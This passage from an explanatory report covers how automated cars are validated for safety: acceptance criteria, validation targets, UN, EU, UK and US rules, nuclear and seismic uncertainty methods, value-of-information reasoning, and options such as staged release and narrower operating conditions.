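Betschinske and colleagues describe the process step by step. Developers first specify the system and look for behaviour that could cause harm. They can set a hazard aside only if people can generally control it or if it causes no injury. Unwarranted emergency braking meets neither condition, because the car behind may not stop in time. For each remaining hazard, the developers set an acceptance criterion. They also search for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that could trigger them, such as a shadow that looks like an obstacle. If they find a serious weakness, they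 change the design or restrict its use and start again.

Next, the developers test individual components and then the whole system in known scenarios. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A final review of all the evidence leads to a recommendation on release. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the fleet, partly to check whether the earlier estimate of residual risk was accurate.

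The standard leaves the developer to choose the principle behind the acceptance criterion. It lists four, among others:

| Principle | What it requires | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth | The cost and effect of further measures |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | Overall risk no higher than that of comparable systems | The risk accepted for those systems |
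| Positive risk balance | Prevent more harm than the system causes | The harm with and without the system |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Add very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

The choice of criterion can change the amount of testing required several-fold. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres and existing automated fleets have one per 5 million. A new car would need 3 million kilometres without an injury crash to show a positive risk balance against human drivers, and 15 million to show that it is at least as good as the existing fleets. Under ALARP, no distance can be set until someone has costed the possible improvements. If a cheap extra sensor would halve the crashes, the developers might have to fit it even though the car already meets both of the other criteria.

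The next step is to turn the criterion into a validation target, the test result that counts as meeting it. In the standard's braking example, the system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If $M$ is the total distance driven in a country each year and $A$ the number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}.$$

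With 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, $B$ is 3 million kilometres. To allow for errors in the statistics, the standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions. If these are 660 billion and 165,000, $B$ rises to 4 million. A safety factor of 2 then doubles it to 8 million. Under the zero-failure formula, the car has to drive 24 million kilometres without unwarranted braking, compared with 9 million before the two adjustments.

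Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is cautious, because most unwarranted braking doesn't cause a collision. But it is also generous, because it ignores the rear-end collisions that an emergency brake cannot prevent. The result depends on several choices by the developers, so it is less precise than it looks.

The standard also requires the test methods to sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios. The interviewees had no established method for this, so following the process still requires judgement.

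### What regulators require

**United Nations.** In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a global technical regulation. A formal notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the first regulation, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the framework to enter into force about a month after its adoption.

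Under the new rules, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its simulators and other test tools are credible, and monitor its cars after release. The central document is a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the technical regulation emphasises this argument instead of setting a single performance figure. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

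Under the European Union's detailed 2022 rules, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may use another if they can justify it.

Showing this with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Until recently, the EU capped registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 per year. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving day and night would need about 2.3 years to reach 30 million hours, so a manufacturer could not produce this evidence before launch.

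Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, therefore describes other ways to estimate the residual risk. Manufacturers can simulate scenarios and weight them by how often they occur, replay whole recorded trips through the current software, or divide a failure into independent parts and test each on the road. The guidance says that weighted simulation gives valid results only if the scenarios are described accurately and completely enough.

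The EU rules also include a minimum set of scenarios. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, as the parked van does, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The list of events to consider includes pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, the case missing from the design of the Uber car in Tempe. Manufacturers must add other reasonably foreseeable critical situations.

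**United Kingdom.** The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk. It rejected an even higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one that could be measured. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

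The draft describes careful driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, because examiners can test behaviour before launch. The government expects cars that behave this way to improve road safety overall, and they may, but behavioural tests are unlikely to find rare faults. A car that fails to detect one pedestrian in 100,000 would have a 99 per cent chance of detecting all 1,000 pedestrians in a test. The law also requires ministers to assess the whole fleet's performance every year, which would provide better evidence about such faults, but only after launch.

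**United States.** Federal law does not require government safety approval before an automated car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and states add their own rules. A draft bill discussed in Congress in January 2026 would have required manufacturers to submit a safety case to the federal road safety agency, though Smart Cities Dive reports that they could have certified it themselves. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced the following month, passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11, according to Congress Docket (2026). A separate transport bill with rules for automated commercial vehicles passed its House committee 62 to 2 in May. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that agreement on the broader legislation remained uncertain.

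### Nuclear plants and earthquakes

Nuclear regulators have a more explicit procedure for deciding how to handle each kind of uncertainty. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to uncertainty in risk assessments, treats parameter, model and completeness uncertainty separately.

For parameter uncertainty, analysts put a probability distribution on each failure probability, carry the distributions through the model of the plant and compare the average result with a limit. They have to account for uncertainty that components share. Suppose a plant loses cooling if two valves of the same type both fail, and the failure probability of that type is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000. Because both valves have the same unknown probability, the average chance of a double failure is 1.8 in a million demands. Treating the two probabilities as independent would give only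 1 in a million, the square of the average failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

Averaging works less well for model uncertainty, because experts may disagree about how to model a process, such as how fast a pump's seals leak once they lose cooling. The analysts identify the assumptions that have credible alternatives and repeat the assessment with those alternatives. If an alternative raises the risk above the limit, the decision depends on the original assumption, and the analysts have to justify that assumption or the plant has to allow for the possibility that it is wrong.

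For completeness uncertainty, analysts can extend the assessment, show that the omitted risk is too small to matter, or limit the decision so that the omission does not affect it. The same approach would work for a car whose assessment leaves out snow. If 1 trip in 10,000 involves snow and the car might fail on every such trip, the omitted risk is far too large for a target of one failure in a million trips. The developers would have to test in snow or exclude it from the operational design domain. They can do this only if somebody has noticed the omission. For unnoticed omissions, nuclear plants rely on safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

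Earthquake specialists face more disagreement about models, because strong earthquakes at any one site are too rare to settle it. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) proposed a formal procedure for using expert judgement. Experts evaluate competing models, including their colleagues' models, and discuss the evidence. A technical integrator then combines their assessments into a distribution meant to represent the views of the informed scientific community. In the most elaborate studies, the integrator also leads the discussions. The procedure leaves a record of who relied on which evidence, so a later reviewer can check the judgement.

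The National Academies panel that reviewed the procedure thought its detailed treatment of uncertainty was most useful while the experts were comparing models. The panel considered simpler calculations sufficient for deciding what to study next. Analysts can vary each assumption between plausible extremes, see how much the estimated hazard changes, and consider what it would cost to learn more.

For the final decision, the panel suggested showing the average hazard according to each expert. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 in 10,000, and the limit for a building is 4. The overall average is 3, so the building passes, but it would fail if the fifth expert were right. Unlike the median, these averages do not depend on how each expert divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. The panel admitted that the averages are an imperfect guide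 to how the estimate might change, because new research could prove all the experts wrong.

### When is another test worth its cost?

The disagreement of the fifth expert matters because resolving it could change the decision. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information. Let $a$ be an action, such as launching a car or cancelling it, $\theta$ the unknown quality of the car, and $U(a,\theta)$ the resulting gain or loss. If $D$ is the result of the next test, the value of that test is

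$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\mid D\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the expected outcome if the developers see the result before they choose, and the second is the expected outcome if they choose now. They should keep testing while $V$ exceeds the cost of the test. If no possible result would change the decision, $V$ is zero and the test is a waste of money, however uncertain the developers are.

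Suppose a company thinks its car has a 90 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being bad. Launching a good car would gain £10 million, and launching a bad one would lose £60 million, including the harm to the public. Launching immediately would gain £3 million on average. The company can also test the car in blocks of 1,000 runs, at £0.5 million per block. A bad car fails in 1 run out of 1,000 and a good car never does, so the company would cancel the launch after any failure.

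The first block has a 63 per cent chance of exposing a bad car. Its value is therefore 0.1 × 0.63 × £60 million, or £3.8 million. Each block without a failure makes the next one less valuable:

| Runs without a failure | Probability that the car is bad | Value of another 1,000 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | £3.8 million | £0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | £1.5 million | £0.5 million |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | £0.56 million | £0.5 million |
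| 3,000 | 0.5% | £0.21 million | £0.5 million |

The company should stop after 3,000 runs. Even a perfect test would then be worth only £0.33 million, less than the cost of another block.

The answer depends on whose losses the company counts. If it would bear only £20 million of the £60 million and ignored the rest, the second block would be worth slightly less than £0.5 million, so the company would stop after 1,000 runs and launch with a 3.9 per cent chance that the car is bad. A regulator can correct this by making the company liable for the full harm or by setting the validation target.

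The problem is more serious if the model omits the relevant hazard. Suppose all the runs use a standing dummy, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the car cannot detect people in wheelchairs. Launching a car with that fault would cost the company £200 million. A test with a dummy in a wheelchair would cost £0.5 million and would certainly reveal the fault, so it would be worth about £4 million, eight times its cost. But the company's model gives the fault a probability of zero, so the calculated value of the test is also zero, and the company would stop testing without running it.

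The company could reserve some probability for hazards not on its list, but it would then have to guess how much harm they might do and which tests might reveal them. An estimate of the missing mass can help with part of this, since it indicates how often new kinds of situation still turn up. The calculation is most reliable for deciding how much of a familiar test to run, and much less reliable for deciding whether the developers have thought of the right tests.

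### What to do when knowledge remains insufficient

Sometimes the tests that would settle the question are too expensive, too slow or unknown. Song and colleagues suggest that a system without enough evidence could operate under restricted conditions, undergo more testing or go back for redesign. Developers can also add safety margins or release the system gradually. These measures address different kinds of uncertainty:

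| Option | Uncertainty it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating conditions | Both kinds: conditions vary less, and there are fewer that the developers know too little about | Unknown hazards within the remaining conditions |
| Add safety margins | Aleatoric variation, and epistemic uncertainty about quantities with a plausible range | Hazards that the margin does not affect |
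| Release in stages | Epistemic, because real operation provides new data | The chance of failure on each trip |
| Do not release | Neither, but it avoids exposing the public to the system | The same ignorance, unless testing continues |

**Narrower conditions.** The car in the van example hits the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 encounters by day and 1 of 50 at night. Even if only a tenth of encounters happen at night, the car becomes almost three times safer if it stops driving then. Its developers also no longer need to know how it behaves on unlit streets, provided it reliably recognises when it is getting dark.

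The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) applies this idea to automated parking. It is a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. In return, these cars must avoid every collision with people or obstacles that cross their path, which is stricter than the general rule for a hidden pedestrian.

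A safety margin can be smaller if the developers know the average of the quantity it protects against. Suppose a car's stopping distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the car is set to stop, on average, 3 metres before an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle in about 1 run out of 740. If the developers are also unsure of the average stopping distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the probability of a collision rises to 9 per cent. A margin of 6.7 metres would bring it back to 1 in 740.

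The unknown average is the same for the whole fleet, so the larger margin does not make every car equally safe. If the average is 4 metres longer than expected, cars with a 3-metre margin will overrun that margin 84 per cent of the time. No stopping margin helps if the car never detects the obstacle, although driving more slowly would still make the impact less severe.

Staged release, in which a fleet grows gradually, limits the harm a fault can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose a fault causes one crash per million kilometres, and engineers need 30 days after the first crash to find the cause and withdraw the cars. If each car drives 200 kilometres a day, a fleet of 10,000 would have about 60 more crashes in that time, while a fleet of 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one more.

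A fault also takes longer to show up in a small fleet. With 100 cars, the first crash would come after 50 days on average, compared with half a day for 10,000. The operator therefore has to wait at each stage until the evidence justifies the next. A clean record supports only a limited amount of further driving, and a fleet that expands on a fixed timetable can easily exceed that amount.

Keeping the car off the road is the right choice if a failure could be catastrophic and even a small trial could not contain it. For an ordinary car, waiting can also cause deaths. A delay that leaves 5 billion miles to human drivers leads to about 11 more deaths if an automated fleet would have 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, and prevents about 11 if it would have 20 per cent more.

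The developers may not know which of these is true, and waiting will help them find out only if they use the time to learn more. They can continue testing with a trained driver at the wheel, or redesign the car so that its safety depends on a simpler part they can test thoroughly, such as an independent emergency brake.
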